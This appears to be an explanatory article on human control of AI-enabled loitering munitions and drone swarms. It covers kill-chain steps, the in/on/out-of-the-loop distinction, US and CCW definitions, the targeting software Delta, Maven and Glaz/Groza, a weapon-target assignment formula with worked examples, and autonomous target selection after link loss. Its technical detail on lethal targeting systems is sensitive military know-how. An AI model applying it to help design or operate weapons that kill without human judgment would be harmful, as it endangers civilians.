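# Human control and command of AI-enabled drone swarms and loitering munitions

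## What are loitering munitions and drone swarms, and where can a human decide?

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. Loitering munitions date from the 1980s and have spread widely since the 2010s, especially in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Swarms are newer and less mature. Both increasingly depend on artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that recognises objects such as vehicles in sensor data.

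As this software does more of the work, it becomes harder to say what the people in charge still decide. A commander can pick out one tank on a screen and order a strike on it, or send a weapon to a stretch of countryside to hit any tank it detects there. Both are human decisions, but the second determines much less about what the weapon will hit. Governments have argued for more than a decade about which decisions a person must make, partly because they use the same words for different weapons.

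### What sets these weapons apart

Loitering munitions were first developed to attack air-defence radars. Air-defence crews had learned to move their missile batteries and switch on their radars only briefly, so a missile aimed at a known position often arrived after the battery had left. A fairly cheap drone could circle overhead until the radar came back on.

A cruise missile normally flies to a target that planners chose before launch, and its designers care more about range and speed than about the ability to wait. The American Tomahawk carries a 450 kg warhead about 1,600 km in roughly two hours. The Israeli Harop, a loitering munition, carries a warhead of about 23 kg and flies at under 200 km/h, but it can stay in the air for about six hours while an operator looks through its camera. Newer Tomahawks can also circle for a while, so the two categories overlap. A reusable armed drone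 such as the American Predator can circle for a whole day, but it fires missiles and flies home, while a loitering munition is itself the missile and has to be cheap enough to lose.

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is the small quadcopter familiar from footage of the war in Ukraine. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's nose and steers it by hand into the target. A basic FPV drone does not search for targets itself, and a person controls it until impact. Journalists and soldiers call both FPV drones and loitering munitions "kamikaze drones", which obscures the difference that matters most for human control.

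A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. If ten drones in a swarm are searching a valley and the defenders shoot one down, the other nine redivide the valley among themselves. Without that coordination, a tenth of the valley would go unsearched unless a person noticed. A hundred FPV drones flown at the same airfield by a hundred pilots are a mass attack, but not a swarm, because each drone is flown separately. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI, that coordination adds a worry that single drones do not raise, which is how an armed drone will behave once it loses contact with the rest of the swarm.

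### Harpy, an autonomous weapon from before modern AI

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes Harpy, a loitering munition with a seeker that detects radar transmissions and homes in on their source. The crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship. It flies to its area, circles, and dives when it detects a radar of the right kind. IAI advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and lists "fire and forget" among its selling points. In normal use, then, the last human decision is to launch it.

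Accounts of Harpy's age differ. The brochure's "over 40 years" of field experience would put it in service by 1985, while other accounts date its production to the late 1980s or its use to the early 1990s. On any of these dates, it is much older than the neural networks that now recognise tanks in video. Harpy can work without them because its targets emit radio signals, and detecting a radio signal is far easier than telling a tank from a tractor.

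Harpy was not the only such weapon. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject in the Pentagon, notes that the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne defensive gun in the 1980s. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Recent AI has widened the range of things a weapon can look for. A machine that recognises vehicles can hunt targets that emit nothing, in places where civilians also drive vehicles.

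### The targeting cycle

Militaries divide an attack into a series of steps called the kill chain. A common American version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Before these steps begin, a commander sets the mission, including the area, the time limits and the kinds of object that count as targets.

| Step | What happens | What a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or a scout detects a possible target | Where to search, and for which types of target |
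| Fix | Analysts or software work out what it is and exactly where | Whether the identification is good enough |
| Track | A sensor follows it as it moves | Whether to keep watching or look elsewhere |
| Target | Staff match a weapon to it and check the law and their orders | Whether to approve the strike |
| Engage | The weapon attacks | Whether to launch and, while a link lasts, whether to abort |
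| Assess | Sensors show what the strike did | Whether to strike again |

The table follows the order for an ordinary guided missile, where someone finds the target and approves the strike before launch. A loitering munition can be launched before anyone has found the target. For example, a unit might suspect that a howitzer is hiding in a wood and launch a munition to look for it. Twenty minutes later the munition's camera shows a gun barrel under netting, the operator confirms what it is, a commander approves the strike, and the munition dives. If a civilian car pulls up beside the gun in the last seconds, the operator can still break off the attack. Every important decision comes after launch, so launching commits the unit to very little. Launching Harpy, by contrast, commits the crew to nearly everything, because they have approved a type of target, in an area, for as long as the fuel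 lasts. The weapon then runs through find, fix, track and engage without further human approval.

It therefore matters which steps a machine performs, as well as how many. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare two cases. In one, a person identifies a target and software then tracks it. In the other, software finds the target and a person then tracks it. They consider the first much less troubling because the person identified the target through their own understanding of the situation. The second can still work, but only if the person properly checks the target the software found.

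Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish between decisions across a whole operation. Leaders decide to begin it, staff then choose targets, and operators then use particular weapons. Software that recommends targets to staff is not a weapon, so it can influence many strikes even if no one has fielded an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a decision "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon may not strike until that person approves. A person on the loop watches and can stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. When people are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop a strike once the weapon is active. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or have too many screens to watch, the strike goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it.

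As the US government uses the term, a person can be "in the loop" without controlling the weapon all the way to the target, though people often assume otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, counts certain fire-and-forget missiles as "in the loop" because a person chose the target, even though the crew may have no way to call them back.

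One weapon can occupy different places on this scale, sometimes within a single flight. The simplest reason is that some weapons have more than one operating mode. IAI offers a smaller relative of Harpy, which carries both a camera and a radar seeker, with either "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation. In "man in the loop" mode, the operator can stop the attack at any stage, according to an IAI statement quoted by the defence publication Janes.

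Policy is another reason. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, since it can carry out a whole mission by itself. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. A military could drop that rule without changing the hardware.

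The third reason is the radio link, whose loss can change the human role without anyone choosing it at that moment. For example, jamming may cut the connection to a munition in flight whose operator must approve each target. If the munition breaks off the attack, the human role stays as it was. If it carries on towards a tank that the operator had already marked, the operator still chose the target but can no longer change that decision. If it begins to look for a tank of its own, the operator is out of the loop. Wood and colleagues describe this kind of autonomy as a fail-safe for missions under electronic attack, and note that such weapons will often not operate autonomously, though they can. Being on the loop depends on the link even more directly, because a supervisor cannot stop the weapon if the command does not reach it.

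### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The most influential definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the category covers systems with a human either "on" or "out of" the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive's wording.

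These definitions classify weapons by what they do without a person, regardless of how sophisticated their electronics are. Harpy counts as autonomous even though its design is decades old. A new drone with an excellent image-recognition network is semi-autonomous if it only chases the tank its operator marked.

Much then depends on what counts as a "specific group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. Homing weapons that find their target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets will be within the seeker's reach when it switches on. Even Harpy might therefore qualify when a crew sends it against one known radar with no other nearby, but not when it patrols for any radar that is transmitting. Just Security describes a harder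 case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. A person selected the formation, but no person has judged whether the lone tank now under a drone's camera belonged to it.

States disagree about how to define autonomous weapons partly because the definition determines who has them and what a treaty would restrict. Lundgren and Wood sort the proposals into a broad "standard view", close to the American one, and narrower "demanding" views. The broad wording covers anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, which the US directive has to exempt by name. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction",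 which allowed Britain to state that it had no such weapons and no plans for any. It has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood also argue that if an autonomous weapon must by definition be able to rewrite its own rules in the field, no one could test it well enough to use it lawfully, and a ban follows from the definition alone.

The same dispute arose in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2025 delegates argued over whether the description should cover weapons that "select and engage" targets or should add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding a function can narrow the description, because a weapon whose operator identifies the targets might then fall outside it. By December the expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), read "identify, select,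 and engage", and it specified that a weapon stays within the description even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's 128 states parties agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. The description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without the operator intervening. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that the description depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose but did not adopt them. The chair also distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have identified from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses what to hit. A weapon that chooses within such a class is still covered. This distinction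 is nearly the same as the American one between a specific group and a general type, which treats Harpy as autonomous. The agreement is a "working characterization" rather than a legal definition, and Turkey stated for the record that it regards the text as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to weapons of every class. Its rules bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Three of these rules directly concern what a person has to know before a strike, and they come up often in arguments about what would make human control "meaningful".

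The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only military targets. If a farmer is driving an old army truck full of vegetables near the front, attackers who know this may not attack it as an army truck. A weapon that identifies the truck by its outline will not give them that information.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A single supply truck parked against the wall of a crowded clinic is a military target, but destroying it would gain little and would probably kill many patients, so the attack would be unlawful.

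The rule of precautions in attack requires taking all feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to break the other two rules. For example, if an operator guiding a munition towards a military bridge sees a school bus drive onto it, the operator turns the munition away and waits for the bus to cross.

That last example needs a camera, a working link and someone watching. The crew of a Harpy has none of these after launch, so it must do its checks before launch and judge proportionality from what it expects to be near any radar that switches on during the flight. That forecast may be reasonable in open desert with good intelligence, but it is much closer to a guess in a city, where an air-defence crew can park its radar beside an apartment block an hour after the launch.

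## How does command software turn a sensor report into a strike order?

A crew that launches a loitering munition usually acts on information from elsewhere. For example, another unit's drone may have filmed a vehicle, somebody identified it, and a headquarters decided it was worth striking. Software now does or supports much of this work. Orchestration software combines sensor data, assigns tasks and coordinates many unmanned systems, so it can influence a strike well before any munition takes off.

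*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes autonomy on the drone from autonomy in the orchestration software. A drone has onboard autonomy if its own computer can, for example, navigate or follow a vehicle without a radio link. The orchestration software has autonomy if a program running elsewhere chooses the target, the weapon or the timing. Either kind can exist without the other. An FPV pilot may steer a simple drone by hand into a truck that software found, ranked and assigned to the pilot's unit. A drone with excellent image recognition may chase a tank that a scout spotted through binoculars. People made more of the decisions that led to the second strike, even though that drone looks more autonomous. CSIS wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software too.

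### One vehicle, from video feed to strike

In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American group assisting Ukraine, traces how the Ukrainian command system Delta handles reports of a vehicle. He wants the US Army to adopt Delta, so his account is favourable. It begins with an operator watching thirty live drone feeds, selected by unit and location from a larger number. Delta also takes in satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Engineers call combining these sources sensor fusion. If a drone films a truck under some trees and an electronic warfare team locates a busy transmitter at the same spot, the two reports together suggest a command vehicle. Fusion can also mistakenly merge two trucks into one record or count one truck twice. The combined picture omits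 anything the sensors missed, and the operator sees only the selected drone feeds.

Recognition software called Avengers then detects a probable vehicle in another crew's feed, and an alert appears beside the video. Avengers scans video that nobody may be watching. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that it identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. At that rate it misses three in ten, and the figure does not show how many alerts are false. The operator looks at the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer", or just "car" or "unknown". A confidence score from the software may not help much. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence.

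When the operator publishes the vehicle to a shared map layer, it becomes a candidate target for every unit with access. The entry records the coordinates, the time, the image and who reported it, so a strike crew can ask whether the vehicle is still there. Larger headquarters nominate targets more formally. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staff take about 24 hours to develop and rank targets for planned American air strikes, mostly in spreadsheets and slides. Staff may drop candidates because they doubt the identification, fear for civilians nearby or have something more important to hit, but the finished list alone does not show the commander which reason applied.

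The software then searches for a weapon. A Delta module called Target Hub shows which units can hit the vehicle. In the main American system, Maven Smart System, a user selects a target that image-recognition software has marked on the screen, then compares aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The software can offer only options that are in its data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a planning tool that finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots for a mission but cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile, because their squadron keeps that record itself.

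Before a drone takes off, somebody has to make sure it will not meet friendly aircraft, air defences or jamming. Delta's Mission Control module lets commanders divide up areas, plan crews' routes and coordinate them with electronic warfare and air-defence units, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions*. The person planning the strike sees the routes that remain open. If the approach safest for civilians below crosses a sector that another unit has reserved, the planner may have to ask to use it.

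A person then approves the strike, unless approval was given earlier. In Andreasen's example, the local commander has already delegated the authority to engage, so the crew does not have to wait for a higher headquarters. Maven can instead pass a request up the chain of command. The approver mostly sees what the earlier steps produced: an image, a label, a position and a proposed weapon.

After a strike is approved, software can also send the order. Maven transfers the target's details and the fire order directly to artillery units, which saves soldiers from retyping coordinates but passes on any wrong ones just as quickly. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, told Janes its software can also send a target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the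 missile. A company representative called this an example of an automated strike "that works". The pilot can still refuse, but may know very little about why the software sent that target.

Finally, staff use a drone or another sensor to check the result, and they record whether to strike again. Video can show that a truck is burning without showing who was in it. If the crew marks the truck as destroyed and moves the camera to the next target, any mistake about who was in the truck is unlikely to be recorded.

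### The numbers behind a recommendation

With one vehicle and one drone, choosing a weapon is easy. With dozens of each, it becomes a mathematical problem called weapon-target assignment. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard formula:

$$\min_{x_{ij}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The software assigns $M$ weapons to $N$ targets. Target $j$ has value $V_j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys it if sent against it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$, and 0 otherwise. The chance that target $j$ survives everything sent against it is $\prod_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$. Multiplying this chance by $V_j$ and adding up the results for all targets gives the value that attackers can expect to leave standing. The software looks for the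 assignment that makes this sum smallest, with each weapon going to exactly one target.

Suppose a unit has two identical munitions and two possible targets, a howitzer and a supply truck. Each munition has a 50% chance of destroying the howitzer and an 80% chance of destroying the truck. Staff have given the howitzer a value of 10 and the truck a value of 2. If both munitions attack the howitzer, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 = 4.5. If they take one target each, it is 10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.4. The software therefore recommends sending both at the howitzer, and the truck drives on. If staff had valued the truck at 5, the recommendation would change:

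| Assignment | Surviving value if the truck is worth 2 | Surviving value if the truck is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both munitions at the howitzer | **4.5** | 7.5 |
| One munition at each target | 5.4 | **6.0** |
| Both munitions at the truck | 10.1 | 10.2 |

The vehicles, munitions and odds are the same in both columns, and only the value staff gave the truck differs. Entering 5 instead of 2 made the truck and its driver a target before the operator saw any recommendation. With any value below about 3.1, the software would have assigned both munitions to the howitzer. The operator can refuse the strike on the truck, but cannot see from the proposed pairing that it depends on that value.

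The formula also requires every weapon to go to a target, so the software cannot recommend holding one back. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows this and adds a cost for each weapon fired. With a cost of 3 per munition and the truck worth 2, the best plan is to send one munition at the howitzer and keep the other. This version counts only surviving targets and the cost of weapons, although Mammadov and colleagues write that better assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage. A truck beside a crowded clinic scores the same as one on an empty road, unless somebody has lowered its value or taken it off the list.

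Fielded systems need not use this formula, but any system that ranks targets needs some measure of each target's value. Commanders set priorities long before computers matched weapons to targets, and they can still do so when priorities are written as numbers. A commander who sets the values personally and checks how changing them affects the results can influence thousands of assignments at once. The danger is that the values come from a default setting or an earlier model's threat estimate, and nobody with authority over the strike ever reviews them. Pytlak and colleagues report that recent methods can solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. At that size, checking the values may be more practical than checking every assignment.

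### Delta and its Russian counterparts

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers fighting in Ukraine's Donbas region. As units needed new functions, its developers added them, including drone coordination, video streaming and secure messaging. Delta therefore suited modern drones before its developers connected it to older military systems. Ukraine now uses about 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that no one could manage them without common software. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, signed a decree to introduce Delta at all levels of the armed forces. But Janes noted that another system, Kropyva, was also popular and that it was unclear whether Delta would become the main one.

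Russia tried for two decades to build a single command system from the top down. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a tactical version that reached production by 2018 but had unreliable data links and performed poorly under electronic warfare. Russian troops in Ukraine turned to commercial tools instead. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat platform for gamers, and planned with a hikers' map app until a version of the app containing spyware circulated among them in early 2025.

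Glaz/Groza came out of the same improvisation but was designed more deliberately. Its developer is unknown, though CSIS lists it among the tools civilian engineers have built for the Russian army. The drone operator places a crosshair on a target in Glaz and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a second soldier's tablet, where Groza calculates how an artillery crew should aim. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza calculates a correction. Newer versions also let units reserve radio frequencies, because Russian drone crews kept jamming one another.

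In August 2025 the Russian defence ministry announced Svod, its attempt at a wider system, and planned field trials for that autumn. Svod is meant to combine data from drones, satellites and other sources into a shared picture for tactical commanders, much as Delta does. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from NATO's centre for command and control (C2COE), finds that Svod mainly filters data and prioritises targets, although it has been described as AI-enabled. That is less than autonomous decision-making, but an automatic priority order can still determine which targets a busy commander considers. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is new or a rearrangement of earlier failed projects.

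### Why American systems remain separate

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, partly because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The system draws on many kinds of data, and in 2024 the American command for the Middle East connected 179 sources to it. Maven includes language models, which can answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Users may then read a summary of the detections instead of the detections themselves, which adds another layer of selection. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal, permanently funded programme.

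Even so, each service runs its own command-and-control effort. The Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System and the Navy has Project Overmatch. The Army has a Maven contract but is also developing Next Generation Command and Control, for which it gave prototype contracts to Lockheed Martin and Anduril. The Marine Corps uses Maven through its own project. Drone makers have their own systems too. CSIS lists Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND among the systems that coordinate their maker's drones but do not solve the wider coordination problem. A unit that buys from both companies needs some way to connect the two systems.

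CSIS traces this fragmentation to the way the Pentagon started with a grand concept for connecting all forces, left each service to interpret it, and put most of its effort into linking older equipment. Ukraine had little to preserve and could start afresh. Secrecy also contributes. Andreasen describes a US drone crew that reports a vehicle by voice or chat and sends a screenshot to its headquarters, where soldiers may enter the target into several programs in turn. If one of them runs on a classified network, the crew may not be able to see what happens to its report.

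This seems to contradict the Pentagon's claim that Maven has replaced work that used to take eight or nine systems. Both can be true, because Maven serves well-connected headquarters much better than a drone crew in the field. CSIS also points out that Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions and managing airspace for thousands of drones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that defence officials floated a joint office that year to combine and expand Maven and another data system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to wider use of such software was getting the military's own data, which units often keep in local files and hesitate to share.

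### How much faster targeting has become

Most published speed figures come from organisations that built, bought or depend on the software. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's 8th Corps that Target Hub cut the wait for a decision from as much as three days to minutes. The corps tested Target Hub and wants to help spread it to other units, and it compares the worst delays under the old procedure with normal operation under the new one. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* gives a similar figure for Delta, citing the New York Times. Militarnyi's *Russian Army Implements Glaz/Groza Command and Control System* relays the Russian armed forces' own account, which puts the time from detection to strike at a few minutes. Similar figures from two enemies suggest that such speeds are possible, but not that they are typical.

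Some of the saved time had been wasted, such as the time spent waiting for a report to reach the right desk. But Target Hub also removes the need to send a report up the chain of command and wait for an answer. An officer further up might have known that a friendly patrol was near the target, or that the house beside it was full of refugees. Whether the faster process is also more careless depends on whether the local commander now gets that information some other way.

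*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that monthly hits recorded in Delta rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The count includes soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and enemy drones that Ukrainian forces shot down. More drones, more fighting or better record-keeping could each explain part of the rise. Units also have a reason to log everything they can, because the ministry presents these records as a way of supporting the units that carry out missions.

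The best-known American figure comes from army exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed the people involved and watched one development exercise, so this is better evidence than a company's advertisement, but it compares an exercise with a war. *Beyond Targeting*, which Probasco co-wrote, repeats the ratio and CSIS quotes it, but neither adds much independent support.

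Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. By 2026, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery had said at Palantir's own conference that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. That figure covers only generating recommendations, which is much easier than judging them.

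US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, a number CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. It is hard to tell how much of that increase came from Maven, because the first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners prepared in advance.

### Jamming, delay and stale data

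Speed helps only if the target information is still accurate when the weapon arrives. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers more than three kilometres in five minutes. A munition with a camera can search for the truck again, but may find a different one at the old position. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even if every part of the drone works.

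Faster software can make a strike more careful as well as quicker, because a target's surroundings can change while the target stays put. American officers used to brief some strikes with slide decks, and Defense One (2023) describes people unsure whether they were looking at version 16 or 17. A slide made in the morning might show a communications site with nobody near it, but by the afternoon there could be civilians at the gate. Live data lets the commander see them, which helps with the legal duty to take precautions.

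That benefit is lost when the connection fails. The NATO centre expects jamming, cyberattacks, overloaded networks and the loss of satellite navigation to weaken Svod, especially if it depends on central servers. The same problems can affect any system that relies on a network. If jamming cuts off the only drone watching a village, no new symbols appear on the map, and a commander may assume the village is empty. Vehicles that the drone reported earlier can stay on the map after they have left. False navigation signals can cause errors that are harder to notice. A tool like Glaz calculates a target's position from the drone's own data, so if false signals make the drone's computer place it 300 metres too far east, the target's coordinates may shift by the same distance. The operator could correctly confirm a howitzer in the image while the artillery crew received the coordinates of a farmhouse.

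## What can a munition do after it loses its operator?

Jamming can cut off a munition from its operator while it is in flight. A basic FPV drone then crashes or drifts off course, because nothing on board can replace its pilot. Drones with more onboard autonomy can carry on without one.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers about why they want munitions that can keep working after losing their operator. Portable Russian jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position, so they break the link in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. Stronger jammers cover much larger areas, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes interferes with Ukrainian drones. Distance and terrain can also break the link, for example when a drone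 dives behind a hill. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 km/h covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a spot the truck has already left.

Some crews avoid jamming by flying drones on a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range to the length of the cable. A drone with software that can complete the attack needs neither a cable nor a radio signal to do so.

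### From holding course to choosing a target

Onboard functions differ in how much of the operator's work they replace:

| Function | What the munition does without a link | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course | Keeps its height, speed and direction | Where to point it |
| Navigating without satellites | Follows a planned route by comparing the ground with stored maps | The route and destination |
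| Following a marked target | Steers onto an object that a person picked out on a screen | The individual target |
| Recognising and choosing a target | Searches, selects an object and attacks it | The area and the types of target |

With the function in the bottom row, the last human decision is which area and type of target to attack. With the other functions, a person has either picked the specific target or must regain the link before the munition can attack.

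Holding course works like cruise control in a car. On one widely used Ukrainian system, a pilot who sees the signal weakening can switch on this function, wait for the drone to pass through the jamming, and start steering again. Navigation without satellites does more, but it doesn't choose the target either. Ukraine's long-range drones cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide and follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. An operator of one of these drones, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page mission plan describing the target and its defences. Operators still fly most of the final approach by hand.

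Terminal guidance, the automatic steering at the end of a flight, usually works by following a marked target. *Ukranian Drones*, a magazine feature about the war in 2025, describes an attack on a warehouse that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. Jamming had stopped another pilot's two attempts with ordinary drones. A different crew then flew a drone with terminal guidance, compared its camera picture with a digital map, agreed on the building and locked on. The link failed during the dive, but the drone still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

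This kind of software follows a patch of an image without needing to identify what the patch shows. During a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, the pilot's cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and the software gave him the option of locking on to it.

Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects and labels them, for example as a tank or a truck. Often an operator looks at the label and decides whether to attack. The munition makes that decision only when it is allowed to attack a recognised target without waiting for confirmation. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that no one had fielded a drone that plans its own route, finds its own target and decides how to strike it, although Russia's V2U had come closest. Harpy has long been able to choose its own targets, but only among radars that are transmitting.

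### Five marks on a tank

On a farm in Maryland, the company Auterion demonstrated terminal guidance with several drones at once by attacking a working British tank from the Cold War. Katrina Manson reported the demonstration for Bloomberg in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a Ukrainian version of her report.

An operator launched five small quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives, and they formed a V. On a handheld display he enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and marked five separate patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. He lifted a red safety cover and pressed a single button. The drones flew the last 200 metres themselves, each fixed on its own patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit its side one after another, and one drone caught fire.

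The operator had chosen the vehicle and the point on it that each drone would strike, so the software did not have to recognise a tank. A lone tank beside a cornfield under a clear sky is also about as easy to follow as a target can be. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the steering works in easy conditions, but it did not test recognition.

Auterion also makes software that finds targets. Meier says that a human commander always checks those targets before a strike, but that the technology could already carry out the whole process without one. He considers using it that way a political decision that his company will stay out of.

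### A target chosen by software

In January 2026, Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company in NATO's start-up programme, tested a drone whose software chose its own target. People defined the mission, set its limits and started it. The drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. A pilot stood by but never stepped in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article. Amir (2026) notes in the headline of the original article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

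Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes software that scores each detected object, using criteria that people can set for the mission, and keeps updating the ranking. If a higher-scoring object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without an operator's approval. The people who set the criteria therefore have the same sort of influence as the staff who assign values in weapon-target assignment, and nobody has to look at the result before the strike.

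If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. It resumes the pursuit when the recogniser again detects the target with enough confidence. That is sensible when a truck passes behind a barn, but a high score for "truck" does not prove that the truck that comes out is the one that went in.

The accounts disagree about whether the drone stayed connected. InternetUA reports that it was BAE Systems' ALMA and was connected throughout. Scaleout names a different aircraft and says it had no network connection. They may be describing different flights at the same event. The standby pilot was on the loop only if the link worked.

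### Why most alarms can be false

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed the type of military vehicle and an identification probability of 89%, and the drone then released its weapon automatically. The software calculates this probability from the image, and it corresponds to a real 11% chance of a mistake only if developers have checked it in similar conditions, with a similar mix of vehicles.

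The mix can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a munition searches an area containing 10 enemy vehicles and 1,000 others, such as cars, vans and tractors. Its recogniser catches 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. On average it will flag 9.5 real targets and 20 vehicles that are not targets. The share of alarms that are right is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 1000} = \frac{9.5}{29.5} \approx 0.32$$

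Only about a third of the alarms are right, even though the recogniser judges 98% of the ordinary vehicles correctly. There are so many of those vehicles that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are targets to find. Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Situation | Right alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
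| The recogniser catches every real target | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% of other vehicles instead of 2% | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| There are only 10 other vehicles in the area | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

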